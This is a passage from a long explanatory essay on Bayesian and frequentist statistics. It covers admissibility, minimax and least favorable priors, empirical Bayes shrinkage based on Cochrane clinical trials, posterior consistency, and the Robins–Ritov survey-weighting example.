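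They proved that a method comes within an infinitesimal of the best average risk, for some prior of this kind, exactly when no rival beats it by at least some fixed positive amount at every parameter value. Using the ten raw readings as estimates meets this condition. James–Stein has lower risk everywhere, but its advantage shrinks toward zero as the true values grow, so it doesn't win by any fixed amount at every parameter value.

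*Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) closed that gap by showing that a method is admissible if and only if it is the best of the ordinary methods under some prior that gives every parameter value a positive, though perhaps infinitesimal, weight. The ten raw readings fail this stricter test, and the single raw reading passes. An intermediate result uses only ordinary numbers. Given an admissible method and any finite list of rivals, there is a prior on finitely many parameter values under which no rival on the list does better on average.

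Wald's connection between admissible methods and priors holds with almost no conditions. Statisticians had added improper priors, limits and technical assumptions to preserve it, and Duanmu and colleagues had worried that it was fragile. But an improper prior that spreads its weight evenly over an infinite range doesn't describe anyone's knowledge. These theorems show that an admissible method behaves as if it were based on a prior, which is much weaker than showing that its user has a good one.

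### Admissible and useless

A method that ignores the data can be admissible. Always guessing that θ is 7 has a risk of 0 when θ is 7. Any method that dominated this guess would also need a risk of 0 there, so it would have to always guess 7 too. The guess is therefore admissible. In the commuter's case, always biking is admissible even though it ignores the forecast. The James–Stein estimator is inadmissible, though hardly anyone would prefer the constant guess to it. When S is less than k − 2, the estimator's multiplier is negative, so it turns positive readings into negative estimates, and setting the multiplier to 0 in those cases lowers the risk.

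Such examples support Steinhardt's objection, in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, that Wald's theorem identifies only local optima. In the comments, Yudkowsky answered that the theorem still shows that non-Bayesian rules give intrinsically wrong answers. He would give up the argument if no algorithm could ever find the superior Bayesian rule in practice, as with a plan to buy the winning lottery ticket. He didn't think Steinhardt had shown this, because he understood the rules in Wald's theorem to be computable. Steinhardt replied that minimax methods are local optima too, but that they have certain nice properties and supply a complete decision rule instead of only a probability distribution.

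Sometimes the better rule is easy to find. Polson and Zantedeschi consider someone who forecasts the next toss of a coin and whose loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual result. If she uses the share of heads so far as her probability of heads, then after ten heads in ten tosses she gives tails a probability of zero, and her loss is infinite if tails comes up. Any coin that can land both ways sometimes produces such a run, so her risk (expected loss) is infinite for every such coin. Adding half a head and half a tail to the count lowers her forecast of heads after that run from 100% to 95.5% and keeps the risk finite for every coin. This is also the Bayes forecast for a standard prior.

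Polson and Zantedeschi say that the user of a dominated method should feel shame rather than guilt. They use the philosopher Bernard Williams's sense of shame, which is falling below one's own standard. The forecaster chose the loss function, and by that measure another forecast is better for every possible coin.

Someone who keeps using a method she knows is inadmissible needs a reason, but there are reasonable ones. Rougier points out that she may not know which method beats it. Switching to some other admissible method wouldn't necessarily help, since that one may be worse at the parameter values that matter. Vassend and colleagues also defend using the James–Stein estimator, because it is simple and the known methods that dominate it have nearly the same risk. It can also be hard to tell whether a method is admissible. When Duanmu and colleagues wrote, it was still unknown whether the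 Graybill–Deal estimator, a standard way to combine several samples that share a mean, is admissible.

Some frequentists reject the standard itself. Vassend and colleagues report that Spanos would disqualify any biased estimator, which rules out all shrinkage estimators. They reply that no estimator is likely to hit the true value exactly with finite data, so it is reasonable to want a lower expected error. That seems right for people who do want it. Polson and Zantedeschi show that a method can be admissible by one criterion and fail another. For example, a forecast that is admissible under logarithmic loss may have prediction intervals that miss their coverage target.

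### The least favorable prior

The minimax methods that Steinhardt favors are usually Bayes methods too. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, describe the search for a minimax method as a game. The statistician picks a method to minimize her worst-case risk, while an opponent called nature picks the prior that maximizes the lowest average risk she can achieve. Statisticians call this the least favorable prior.

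For the commuter with a forecast, the least favorable prior gives rain a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. Her lowest possible average cost under that prior is 3.29. She can guarantee that average whatever the weather by driving whenever the forecast is rain and, when it is sun, driving with probability 2/7 and taking transit otherwise. Lecture notes from KTH, a university in Stockholm, prove the general rule that if a Bayes method's risk is never higher than its average under its own prior, the method is minimax and the prior is least favorable. This holds because any other method has at least as high an average risk under that prior, and a method's worst-case risk can't be lower than its average.

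Without the forecast, the same costs lead to a different least favorable prior, with a 60% chance of rain. But hearing a forecast doesn't change the chance that it will rain tomorrow. The least favorable prior depends only on the costs and the quality of the data, so it would be the same in a dry climate as in a wet one. If it rains on 30% of days, the minimax method still costs her 3.29 a day on average, while biking or driving according to the forecast costs 1.9.

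The single reading gives a similar result if the analyst knows that θ lies between −1 and 1. The estimate X/2 has a worst-case risk of 0.5. The minimax estimate is the hyperbolic tangent of X, a curve that follows X near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Its worst-case risk is about 0.45, and it is the Bayes estimate for a prior under which θ is either −1 or 1, with equal probability. Few people would believe that prior. If θ is spread evenly over the range, X/2 has an average risk of 0.33 and the minimax estimate about 0.40.

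For wider ranges the least favorable prior is more complicated, and statisticians look for it numerically. Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026), in *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, start with equal weights on a grid of θ values, find the Bayes estimate for those weights, and simulate its risk at each value. They then increase the weights where the risk is high and repeat. This is close to what the bettor did with her experts, except that here the θ values with the largest losses gain weight. For limits on θ from 1 to 4, the resulting estimates had a worst-case risk about 6% to 18% lower than that of the best rule that multiplies X by a constant. No method could have lowered that rule's worst-case risk by more than 20%.

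Aradillas Fernández and colleagues warn that a prior can be very nearly least favorable and still lead to a method that is far from minimax. For example, if the commuter's probability of rain is slightly above 6/7, her Bayes method is to drive every day, which gives a loss of 5 when it is sunny. If θ can be any number, no ordinary prior is least favorable for a single reading. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) shows that even then, a minimax method's average risk is within an infinitesimal of the lowest possible for some prior with infinitesimal weights.

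Frequentists and Bayesians can therefore agree on the mathematics and much of the computing, but they disagree about how to choose the prior. A Bayesian wants a prior that reflects how often it rains, or at least what the commuter believes about it, and will say that planning for an 86% chance of rain in a desert wastes money. A frequentist can answer that she doesn't believe the 86% and only uses it to find a method whose cost has a known limit.

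The frequentist still has to supply some knowledge of θ in many problems. Montiel Olea and Zubova apply their method to the effects of economic shocks such as tax changes. One standard estimate of these effects has little bias but varies a lot, and another is steadier but biased. Combining the two requires a limit on the bias, which serves the same purpose as the range from −1 to 1. They get this limit by assuming that the forces left out of the model behind the steadier estimate explain at most 1% of the variation that model can't account for.

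## Where a good prior comes from

A statistician can use a least favorable prior to find a minimax method without believing the prior. But to get the best average performance, they need a prior close to the truth, so they need a source for one and a way to find out if it is wrong.

### Asking people who know

When no relevant data exist, the analyst can ask experts, which statisticians call elicitation. Few people can describe a whole distribution, so the interviewer asks for a few numbers and fits a curve to them. A typical procedure is:

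1. Give the experts a summary of the evidence and some practice in judging probabilities.
2. Ask each expert privately for a value that the parameter is equally likely to be above or below. Then ask for a value that it has one chance in four of exceeding, and another that it has one chance in four of falling below.
3. Fit a distribution to the answers and show the expert what else it implies.
4. Let the expert revise. With several experts, average their distributions or ask the group to agree on one.

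Suppose a cardiologist thinks a new drug has a 50% chance of lowering blood pressure by more than 6 points and a 25% chance of lowering it by more than 9. A normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 4.4 fits both estimates. It also implies a 9% chance that the drug raises blood pressure. If she finds that too high, she has to change one of her estimates or use a different distribution.

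The main problem is overconfidence. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for 98% intervals on quantities they could have looked up in an almanac, and about 43% of the true values fell outside the intervals. If the errors were roughly normal, the intervals were three times too narrow, so the students understated the variance by a factor of nine. In the single-reading example, a factor of three was enough to cancel the benefit of the prior.

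Experts can do much better than this. When American weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, but they forecast the same kind of event every day and soon learn the result. A cardiologist may wait years to learn how a drug performed. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a method for such cases. The analyst also asks the experts questions whose answers she already knows, and gives more weight to those who do well on them. This can expose a badly calibrated expert if the test questions resemble the real one.

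### Ruling out the absurd

A weakly informative prior uses only knowledge that hardly anyone would dispute. For example, *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2021) reanalyzes the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial, which compared a new strategy for guiding treatment with an old one. The hazard ratio, the death rate under the new strategy divided by the rate under the old one, was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.02). Because the interval just included 1, the investigators concluded that the new strategy did not reduce deaths.

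An analyst might give the logarithm of the hazard ratio a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This puts 95% of the probability between a sevenfold reduction in the death rate and a sevenfold increase, and it leaves the estimated hazard ratio at 0.75. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate would be 0.84. Van Zwet and Gelman point out in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) that advice to use weakly informative priors leaves open how informative they should be.

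The analyst can test such a prior by checking what it predicts. A standard deviation of 1 implies that nearly half of all treatments would at least halve or at least double the death rate. Doctors don't expect such large effects so often, so the prior is too wide, even though it looks cautious.

### Estimating the prior from similar cases

If the analyst has many similar problems, she can estimate the prior from them, an approach called empirical Bayes. Suppose the true values measured by ten instruments come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown variance v. The average squared reading then estimates v + 1, and the Bayes multiplier v/(v + 1) calculated from that estimate is nearly the James–Stein factor.

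Ten readings give only a rough estimate of v. If their squares add up to 20, the natural guess is v = 1, but a 95% confidence interval for v runs from 0 to about 5. A hierarchical Bayesian model gives v its own prior and averages over the values of v that are plausible given the data, so the intervals for the ten true values include the uncertainty about v.

The same idea works for online experiments in which a company compares two versions of a product. According to *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), the company can fit the amount of shrinkage to the effects found in its own experiments, shrinking noisier measurements more. Medical statisticians also borrow from earlier trials, and *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (2025) extends one method of doing this to cases with only one earlier study.

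The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) compares methods for estimating a drug's effect in different groups of patients. Normal priors tended to do worse when a single patient characteristic, such as age, caused most of the variation in the effect, because a normal distribution gives little probability to one large effect among many small ones. A "horseshoe" prior, which shrinks small effects strongly but leaves a few large ones mostly intact, seemed to suit that case better.

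### A prior from 23,551 clinical trials

Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn estimated a prior for treatment effects from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of reviews of medical research. They took the main result of each of 23,551 randomized trials and divided the estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-value. A result is significant at the 5% level if its z-value is above 1.96 or below −1.96. They wanted to know the distribution of the signal-to-noise ratio, the true effect divided by the same standard error.

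Nobody observes the true effects, but each z-value is a signal-to-noise ratio plus random error with variance 1. The researchers fitted the z-values with a mixture of four normal distributions centered at zero, then subtracted 1 from each variance to remove the error. For example, the first distribution has a standard deviation of 1.17, so its variance is 1.37. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.37, or a standard deviation of 0.61.

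The last two columns of this table apply Bayes' theorem to a trial that only just reaches significance, with z = 1.96:

| Component | Share of all trials | SD of z-values | SD of signal-to-noise ratios | Share of trials with z = 1.96 | Part of the estimate to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 1.17 | 0.61 | 26% | 27% |
| 2 | 31% | 1.74 | 1.42 | 36% | 67% |
| 3 | 30% | 2.38 | 2.16 | 34% | 82% |
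| 4 | 7% | 5.73 | 5.64 | 4% | 97% |

Averaging the last column, weighted by the one before it, gives 63%. If a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 9.8 points with a standard error of 5, the Bayes estimate is about 6.2 points. Stronger results shrink less, to about 81% of the trial's estimate at z = 4 and 90% at z = 6.

The shrinkage is large because most trials have little power. Researchers usually plan for an 80% or 90% chance of detecting an effect that would matter to patients, but the median trial in the database had only a 13% chance of detecting its treatment's true effect. Van Zwet and colleagues explain that the planning wasn't necessarily wrong, since many treatments work less well than people hoped. With such low power, an estimate usually reaches significance only when chance makes it larger than the true effect. The median just-significant estimate is about 1.7 times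 the true effect.

Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues later used the same distribution in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (2023) to describe trials with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. In these trials, the estimated effect is in the right direction 95% of the time, but an identical repeat would be significant in the same direction only 37% of the time.

They also calculated the coverage of the usual 95% confidence intervals. It is 97% for the 71% of trials that aren't significant and 89% for the rest, or about 95% overall. As with the precise and crude instruments, the guarantee holds on average but coverage is poor in some cases, here the significant results, which readers are most likely to act on.

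The prior doesn't always make a treatment look worse. Applied to ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, the fitted distribution moves the hazard ratio from 0.75 to about 0.84, but it also gives a 91% probability that the new strategy reduced deaths, which is more favorable than concluding that it did not.

*Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials* tests the method using Cochrane reviews, which combine several trials of the same treatment. The shrunken estimates had smaller errors and less bias than the usual ones, and their intervals had better coverage, both overall and among significant trials. The test used the same database as the prior, so it can't show how well the prior suits other trials.

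### Which trials count as similar

An analyst who uses the Cochrane prior treats a new trial as exchangeable with those in the database, meaning she has no reason beforehand to expect its signal-to-noise ratio to differ from theirs. But she usually knows something about the disease, the drug and the sponsor, and a prior based on a narrower collection of trials can give a different answer.

van Zwet and Gelman fitted one prior to 86 repeated psychology experiments and another to 178 late-stage drug trials that used a placebo. A just-significant estimate should be divided by 1.7 under the first prior and by 1.15 under the second. If the blood pressure drug was in a late-stage trial against a placebo, its estimated effect of 9.8 points would shrink to 8.5 instead of 6.2. The narrower collection is more relevant, but the analyst can't estimate its distribution as accurately from 178 trials as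 from 23,551.

A collection can also mislead by leaving out unpublished results. If trials that found little effect are missing, the fitted prior will be too wide and will shrink estimates too little. In *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) estimated from results in 326,060 abstracts of medical papers that significant results were between 7 and 25 times as likely to appear in an abstract as other results. For Cochrane, they couldn't rule out that there was no such selection, and the upper limits on this ratio were between 2 and 3.

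They warn that empirical Bayes results can be highly sensitive to the estimated prior, so they put confidence intervals around the results themselves. For a trial with a z-value of 2.22, they would keep between 63% and 67% of the estimate. The Cochrane mixture gives 66%, so two very different collections lead to nearly the same shrinkage. Allowing for publication bias in the Cochrane data made most of their intervals much wider.

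van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, have since adjusted for publication bias in 16 collections, including 27,513 Cochrane studies. For a just-significant Cochrane result, the probability that the direction is right is 90%, and the probability of a successful repeat is 30%. In the other collections, from fields such as economics, psychology and ecology, the first figure ranges from 81% to 97%.

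In a 2020 draft of their paper, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn expected objections from both schools. A frequentist may prefer to compare a trial only with imaginary repetitions of itself, while a Bayesian may think prior knowledge should be more specific than a broad average. In *A Blizzard of Power Puzzles Replicate in Meta-Research* (2026), Mayo is skeptical, remarking wryly on researchers who invent a "superpopulation of treatments" and then blame p-values for exaggerating effects.

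In *‘Low power’ and an all too standard error* (2026), Mayo argues that the exaggeration comes from misusing the test. As with the water plant, a significant result is good evidence only that the effect is larger than some value well below the estimate. She adds that the usual error rates don't apply if researchers report only their significant results.

This is right about what a test shows, but a doctor weighing a drug's benefit against its side effects needs an estimate of the benefit. Adding an interval doesn't fully solve the problem, because the intervals from significant trials also miss the true effect too often. In *Understanding p-values* (2024), Gelman accepts both approaches and treats them as different averages, one assuming no effect and the other taken over an estimated population of effects.

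### Priors chosen for their coverage

Some Bayesians choose a prior based on how the resulting method behaves. The oldest such prior comes from the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who wanted a rule that would give the same answer however the analyst expressed the parameter. A flat prior doesn't do this, since a prior that is flat for a probability isn't flat for the corresponding odds. Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameter values. For the probability of heads, this prior gives the forecaster's extra half a head and half a tail.

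José Bernardo's reference priors, introduced in 1979, maximize how much the analyst can expect to learn from the data. For a single parameter in a regular model, the reference prior is usually Jeffreys's prior. With several parameters, it can depend on which of them the analyst cares about most.

A probability-matching prior gives credible intervals whose frequentist coverage is close to their posterior probability. In 1963, Welch and H. W. Peers studied one-sided limits, such as a value that θ exceeds with posterior probability 95%, in smooth one-parameter models for continuous data. They proved that with Jeffreys's prior, the gap between this probability and the limit's coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. With other priors, it generally shrinks only as 1/√n. For ordinary two-sided intervals, the errors at the two ends largely cancel, so the gap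 shrinks as 1/n with other smooth priors too.

For example, suppose devices fail at random at a constant rate λ, and an analyst observes the lifetimes of five of them. With a flat prior on λ, the 95% lower limit is correct 88% of the time and the 95% upper limit 98% of the time. With 100 devices, the figures are about 94% and 96%. With Jeffreys's prior, which is proportional to 1/λ here, both limits are correct exactly 95% of the time for any number of devices.

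A Bayesian who picks a prior for this reason is no longer using it to describe what anyone knows about λ, and she is judging it by the test Neyman proposed. She also gives up most of the gain in average performance, which comes from knowing which parameter values are likely. She still gets a full posterior, which she can use to predict new data or make decisions. These concessions apply only to problems where she has little prior knowledge or chooses not to use it. Intervals from the Cochrane prior have no need to match confidence intervals, since that prior is useful because its intervals differ from them.

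### When the data outweigh the prior

With enough data, the choice of prior may hardly matter. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes this precise for independent observations under these conditions:

- The model is correct and has a fixed number of parameters.
- The model is regular, which means roughly that its probabilities change smoothly with θ, that different values of θ are distinguishable, and that the true value isn't at the edge of the possible range.
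- The prior density is continuous and positive around the true value.

As the number of observations n grows, the posterior then approaches a normal distribution centered at the maximum likelihood estimate. For one parameter, its variance is 1/(nI), where I is the Fisher information in a single observation. Over repeated data sets, the maximum likelihood estimate varies around the true value with nearly the same variance. The 95% credible interval and the usual 95% confidence interval therefore converge, and the credible interval's coverage approaches 95%.

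The logarithm of the posterior is the logarithm of the prior plus one term for each observation and a constant. As observations accumulate, the prior's term stays the same size while the sum of the observation terms grows.

Suppose two doctors want to know how often a treatment succeeds. One uses a flat prior. The other is optimistic, with a prior equivalent to having already seen 8 successes and 2 failures, on top of a prior that carries no weight of its own. Her prior mean is 80%. Then 30% of the patients recover:

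| | 6 successes in 20 patients | 600 successes in 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prior: estimate | 32% | 30.0% |
| Flat prior: 95% credible interval | 15% to 52% | 28.0% to 32.0% |
| Optimistic prior: estimate | 47% | 30.2% |
| Optimistic prior: 95% credible interval | 29% to 64% | 28.3% to 32.3% |
| Exact 95% confidence interval | 12% to 54% | 28.0% to 32.1% |

After 20 patients, the doctors could reasonably make different decisions, but by 2,000 they have almost nothing to disagree about. If the optimist had given success rates below 50% a prior probability of zero, however, no amount of data would have brought her estimate to 30%.

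The theorem doesn't give a sufficient sample size, and it can fail when the number of unknowns grows with the data. It also doesn't apply to the Cochrane prior in the usual way. Van Zwet and Gelman note that a prior on the signal-to-noise ratio implies a narrower prior on the effect itself as the trial gets larger. If the prior on the signal-to-noise ratio were a single normal distribution, the estimate would shrink by the same proportion in a trial of a million patients as in a trial of a hundred. A prior with heavier tails avoids this because it shrinks large z-values very little, and in practice the wide fourth component of the Cochrane mixture has the same effect.

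### Whose prior counts

Many studies are too small for the data to settle the matter, so people still argue about whose prior to use. Matloff and Harrell debated this on the social network X in March 2025. Matloff accepted empirical Bayes and priors that are actually known, but he wanted subjective priors kept out of research because researchers can check a frequentist's assumptions against the data but can't check a feeling.

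Harrell replied that the objectivity of frequentist methods had always been an illusion. When Matloff gave approximate normality as an example of an assumption that people can verify, Harrell answered that verifying it takes a surprisingly large sample. He added that using the data to decide whether to assume normality also distorts the error rates of the method used next.

Another participant suggested trying several priors to see how much the answer changes. Matloff thought this was no help, because the prior has added nothing if the answers agree, and nobody knows which is right if they differ. He has a point, but knowing that the answers differ is still useful. A reader can tell from the two doctors' estimates of 32% and 47% that 20 patients aren't enough to settle the question, whichever doctor is right.

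Gelman answers the objection that priors are subjective by arguing that the data model usually needs as much judgment as the prior. He finds it odd that people agonize over the prior and then adopt a conventional data model with little thought. In the voting example, the error came from assuming that income had the same effect in every state, and a frequentist could have made the same assumption.

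Still, the two kinds of judgment aren't equally easy to check. Five hundred measurements of one physical constant show a lot about how the instrument's errors vary. But all 500 share the same value of θ, so they can't show how often values like it occur. They can show that a prior was wrong only if it put the constant clearly in the wrong place, and by then the data have usually outweighed it.

This difference largely disappears when the analyst has many parameters to learn from. The Cochrane data contain 23,551 treatment effects, so the researchers could check the fitted distribution against a histogram, as they would check a model for the data. Matloff accepts empirical Bayes, so he would probably allow a prior of this kind. He would still have to choose which trials to include, and for a just-significant drug trial that choice could determine whether the estimate shrinks by 13% or by 37%.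 Frequentists also have to choose a reference class when a doctor tells a patient, as Matloff would, that a certain percentage of "people like you" relapse.

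## Problems where the prior or the model misleads

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that people with different priors normally come to agree as data accumulate, provided the model is correct and has a fixed number of parameters. Many problems don't meet those conditions, either because they have more unknowns than observations or because nobody believes the model is exactly right. The posterior can then concentrate around a wrong answer as data accumulate.

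### A prior that data can't correct

Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published the best-known example in 1986. Suppose an instrument measures θ with random error, and a statistician knows only that the errors are symmetric around zero. She has to estimate both θ and the error distribution, whose shape takes infinitely many numbers to describe. She gives θ a normal prior and the error distribution a Dirichlet process prior, a standard prior over distributions that is centered on an initial guess. Her guess is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, and her prior also allows shapes far from it.

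A Dirichlet process prior centered on a Cauchy curve seems flexible about the shape of the errors. But distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process put all their weight on separate points, so under this prior measurements should often repeat exactly. Real measurements rarely do, so under the posterior nearly every one counts as a fresh draw from the Cauchy curve. The estimate of θ therefore barely reflects the evidence in the data about the real shape of the errors.

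Suppose θ is 0 and the errors cluster tightly around −2 and +2, half in each place. Under the Cauchy curve, the best-fitting θ minimizes (1 + (2 − θ)²)(1 + (2 + θ)²). This product is 25 at the true value, but only 16 at θ = 1.73 and θ = −1.73. After 10,000 measurements the posterior will almost certainly sit near one of those two wrong values. Which one depends on whether more errors happened to fall near +2 or near −2, so the posterior can jump between them as more data arrive. If the statistician had centered the prior on a normal curve instead, her estimate would have been close to the average of the measurements, and so close to the true value of 0.

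Bruinsma and colleagues quote Diaconis and Freedman's conclusion that "in high-dimensional problems, arbitrary details of the prior really matter". This is compatible with Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem that, roughly, the posterior converges to the truth for every parameter value outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues prove a stronger version in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, but warn that this exceptional set can be quite large when there are infinitely many unknowns. In the measurement example it can include any smooth error distribution, since a Dirichlet process gives all of them probability zero. The statistician is certain in advance that the truth lies outside the exceptional set, much as Dawid's coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated.

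### A survey with known selection probabilities

In 1997, James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example that is harder for a Bayesian to blame on one unlucky prior than the previous result. A simple frequentist method solves the problem, but Bayesian methods fail with a large class of priors.

Ritov and colleagues illustrate such a problem with a survey to find out how many students are firstborn. Suppose an education ministry has a long file on every student in the country. It draws n files at random and interviews only some of those students, because interviews are expensive. The ministry sets the chance of an interview, π(x), and therefore knows it. This chance depends on the file x in a complicated way but is never below some positive number δ.

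Let θ(x) be the unknown share of firstborns among students with file x. The ministry can estimate the overall share with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which counts each interviewed firstborn as 1/π(x) and everybody else as 0, then averages over all n students. An interviewed firstborn who had a 10% chance of being chosen counts as ten. A student with file x contributes π(x) × θ(x) × 1/π(x) = θ(x) on average, so the estimate is right on average whatever the function θ(x) is.

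Each student's contribution lies between 0 and 1/δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²δ²). Setting this equal to α and solving for ε gives an error of at most

√(ln(2/α) / (2nδ²))

with probability at least 1 − α. For n = 100,000, δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, that is about 0.043. Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, use this bound to build a confidence interval that is valid at any sample size. It is cautious. With the same n and δ, the standard error can't exceed about 0.0095 whatever θ(x) is, and for n = 1,000 the bound is 0.43, which is nearly useless for a share between 0 and 1.

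A Bayesian needs the likelihood. For a student with file x, the probability of the data is:

- π(x)·θ(x) for an interviewed firstborn
- π(x)·(1 − θ(x)) for an interviewed student who isn't firstborn
- 1 − π(x) for a student whom the ministry didn't interview

The factors involving π are known and multiply the likelihood by the same amount for every possible θ(x), so they cancel when the analyst scales the posterior to a total probability of 1. The selection probabilities can therefore affect the posterior only through the prior. If the prior treats θ and π as independent, the posterior is the same whatever interview plan the ministry used.

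This is a serious loss. Suppose half the students have a 90% chance of an interview and 60% of them are firstborn, while the other half have a 10% chance and 20% of them are firstborn. Overall, 40% of the students are firstborn, but 56% of those interviewed are. An analyst who has only the interviews and can't connect them to π can't correct for this bias.

Ritov and colleagues prove the point with a construction where each student has one characteristic. The chance of an interview jumps between 1/4 and 3/4 in such a fine, irregular pattern that hardly any two sampled students fall in the same stretch of it. In one possible world, 5/8 of every kind of student are firstborn. In another, the share of firstborns among each kind equals that kind's chance of an interview, so the overall share is 1/2. In both worlds the ministry interviews half the students it draws, and 5/8 of those are firstborn.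 Someone who doesn't know the pattern can't tell the worlds apart, however large the sample, but the ministry, which does know it, can get the right answer by weighting. Robins and Ritov prove more generally that an estimator that doesn't use π can't be uniformly consistent. At any sample size, it is still far off for some functions θ(x).

Ritov and colleagues think a reasonable person would have an independent prior, because a statistician who has already decided how likely various students are to be firstborn has no reason to change her mind when she sees the interview plan. Robins and Ritov showed that, under certain conditions, a subjective Bayesian must have an independent prior once she has asked the survey's designer for an opinion about θ. But few analysts get to ask the designer. An analyst who suspects that the ministry favored students who answer the phone, and that firstborns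 answer more often, has beliefs that connect θ with π.

### Sims's answer and its successors

Robins and Wasserman were replying to the economist Christopher Sims, who had defended the Bayesian approach. By their account, Sims proposed keeping only the weighted value for each student, either 1/π(x) or 0, and fitting a Bayesian model to those values. The result closely matches the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. He also pointed out that if θ(x) changes smoothly with x, the interviewed students provide information about similar students who weren't interviewed.

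Robins and Wasserman accept that smoothness helps when the file has a few entries. With 100,000 entries, hardly any two students are similar, so the prior would have to make θ(x) extremely smooth, which introduces a large bias. They agree that Sims's weighted values and a prior carefully built around π both work. But they call this "frequentist pursuit", because the analyst manipulates a Bayesian method until it gives the frequentist answer. They see nothing wrong with doing this, but ask why anyone would bother.

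Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, describe another proposal by Sims that seems more natural. The analyst splits the range of π into segments, estimates the share of firstborns separately in each, and combines the results according to how many students belong to each segment. The prior allows the share to differ between segments, without saying in which direction. For the example above with n = 100,000, the methods compare as follows:

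| Method | Estimate (truth: 40%) | Margin of error it reports, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, unrelated flat prior for each of a million kinds of student | 50% | under 0.1 |
| Prior that assumes a common average and ignores π | 56% | 0.4 |
| Sims's segments, split by π | 40% | 0.6 |
| Horvitz–Thompson | 40% | 0.7 |

The priors that ignore π lead to small margins of error around wrong answers. The flat priors are less cautious than they look, because the average of a million unrelated quantities, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, is almost certain to be close to one half. The segment method does slightly better than Horvitz–Thompson, and its prior is one that a person worried about biased selection might really hold. So the example is strong evidence against the independent prior, but much weaker evidence against Bayesian methods in general. It does show that a Bayesian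 may have to know the frequentist solution to notice which feature the prior needs.

The second prior in the table is similar to one Longhai Li proposed in 2010. Li's method does well when selection is unrelated to the outcome. Datta and Polson simulated that case with 100 observations, 1,000 kinds of unit and selection probabilities as low as 1%. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.07 for Li's method and 0.15 for Horvitz–Thompson. When they made selection depend partly on the outcome probability, Li's estimates were too high, and a method that grouped similar selection probabilities had the smallest errors. Datta and Polson cite Antonio Linero, who points out that such seemingly harmless priors in effect assume there is little selection bias.

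Weighting can also go wrong. In a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu, which Datta and Polson retell, a circus owner wants the total weight of 50 elephants and plans to weigh Sambo, an average one, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random choice that gives Sambo a 99% chance and each other elephant a 1 in 4,900 chance. If Sambo is picked, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is barely more than Sambo's weight. If Jumbo, the largest, is picked, it is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimate is right on average but far off whichever elephant is picked. A common repair, the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights, which here gives 50 times the weight of the elephant picked. In the student survey, the requirement that π(x) stay above δ guards against such cases.

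Ritov and colleagues built a prior that depends on π and reproduces the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, but it fails on other questions about the same survey, such as how many firstborns there are among students with a high chance of an interview. They illustrate the problem with two unrelated images, a simulated astrophysical jet and a human spine. They added noise to one image and cleaned it up using a normal prior for the brightness of each pixel. The cleaned image's mean squared error was about 65% lower than the noisy one's. They then estimated the sum of the first image's pixels, weighted by the brightness of the matching pixels in the second. The typical error was 1.04 using the noisy image and 19.01 using the cleaned one. The prior had pulled each pixel a little toward the average. Such small errors usually cancel in a sum, but here they didn't because the two images happened to have similar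 patterns of light and dark.

*On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) gives a Bayesian reply that changes the question to one about new samples. It predicts them from the posterior for each group, simulates who would answer under the known selection probabilities π, and ends up with a formula close to Horvitz–Thompson. This uses π without putting it in the prior. The match is close only if the prior for each group is wide. If the prior variance is 1 and each group has one observation with variance 1, the formula gives half the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. The blogger admits that this is a lot of work for a result the frequentist gets easily, and in real surveys prefers to model how the groups are related.

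### Weighting the posterior

Other researchers have changed the updating rule to use weights directly. *Causal predictive inference and target trial emulation* (2022) explains that this is necessary because standard Bayesian inference requires a full model of the seen and unseen data, and such a model does not include weights. *A Bayesian view of doubly robust causal inference* (2017) derives the weights from importance sampling, which uses data from one distribution to learn about another.

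Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, keep the prior but raise each observation's likelihood to the power of its weight, the inverse of its probability of selection. An interviewed student who had a 10% chance of selection would affect the posterior as much as ten identical students. "Post-Bayesian" is their term for methods that keep a prior and a posterior but relax Bayes' theorem.

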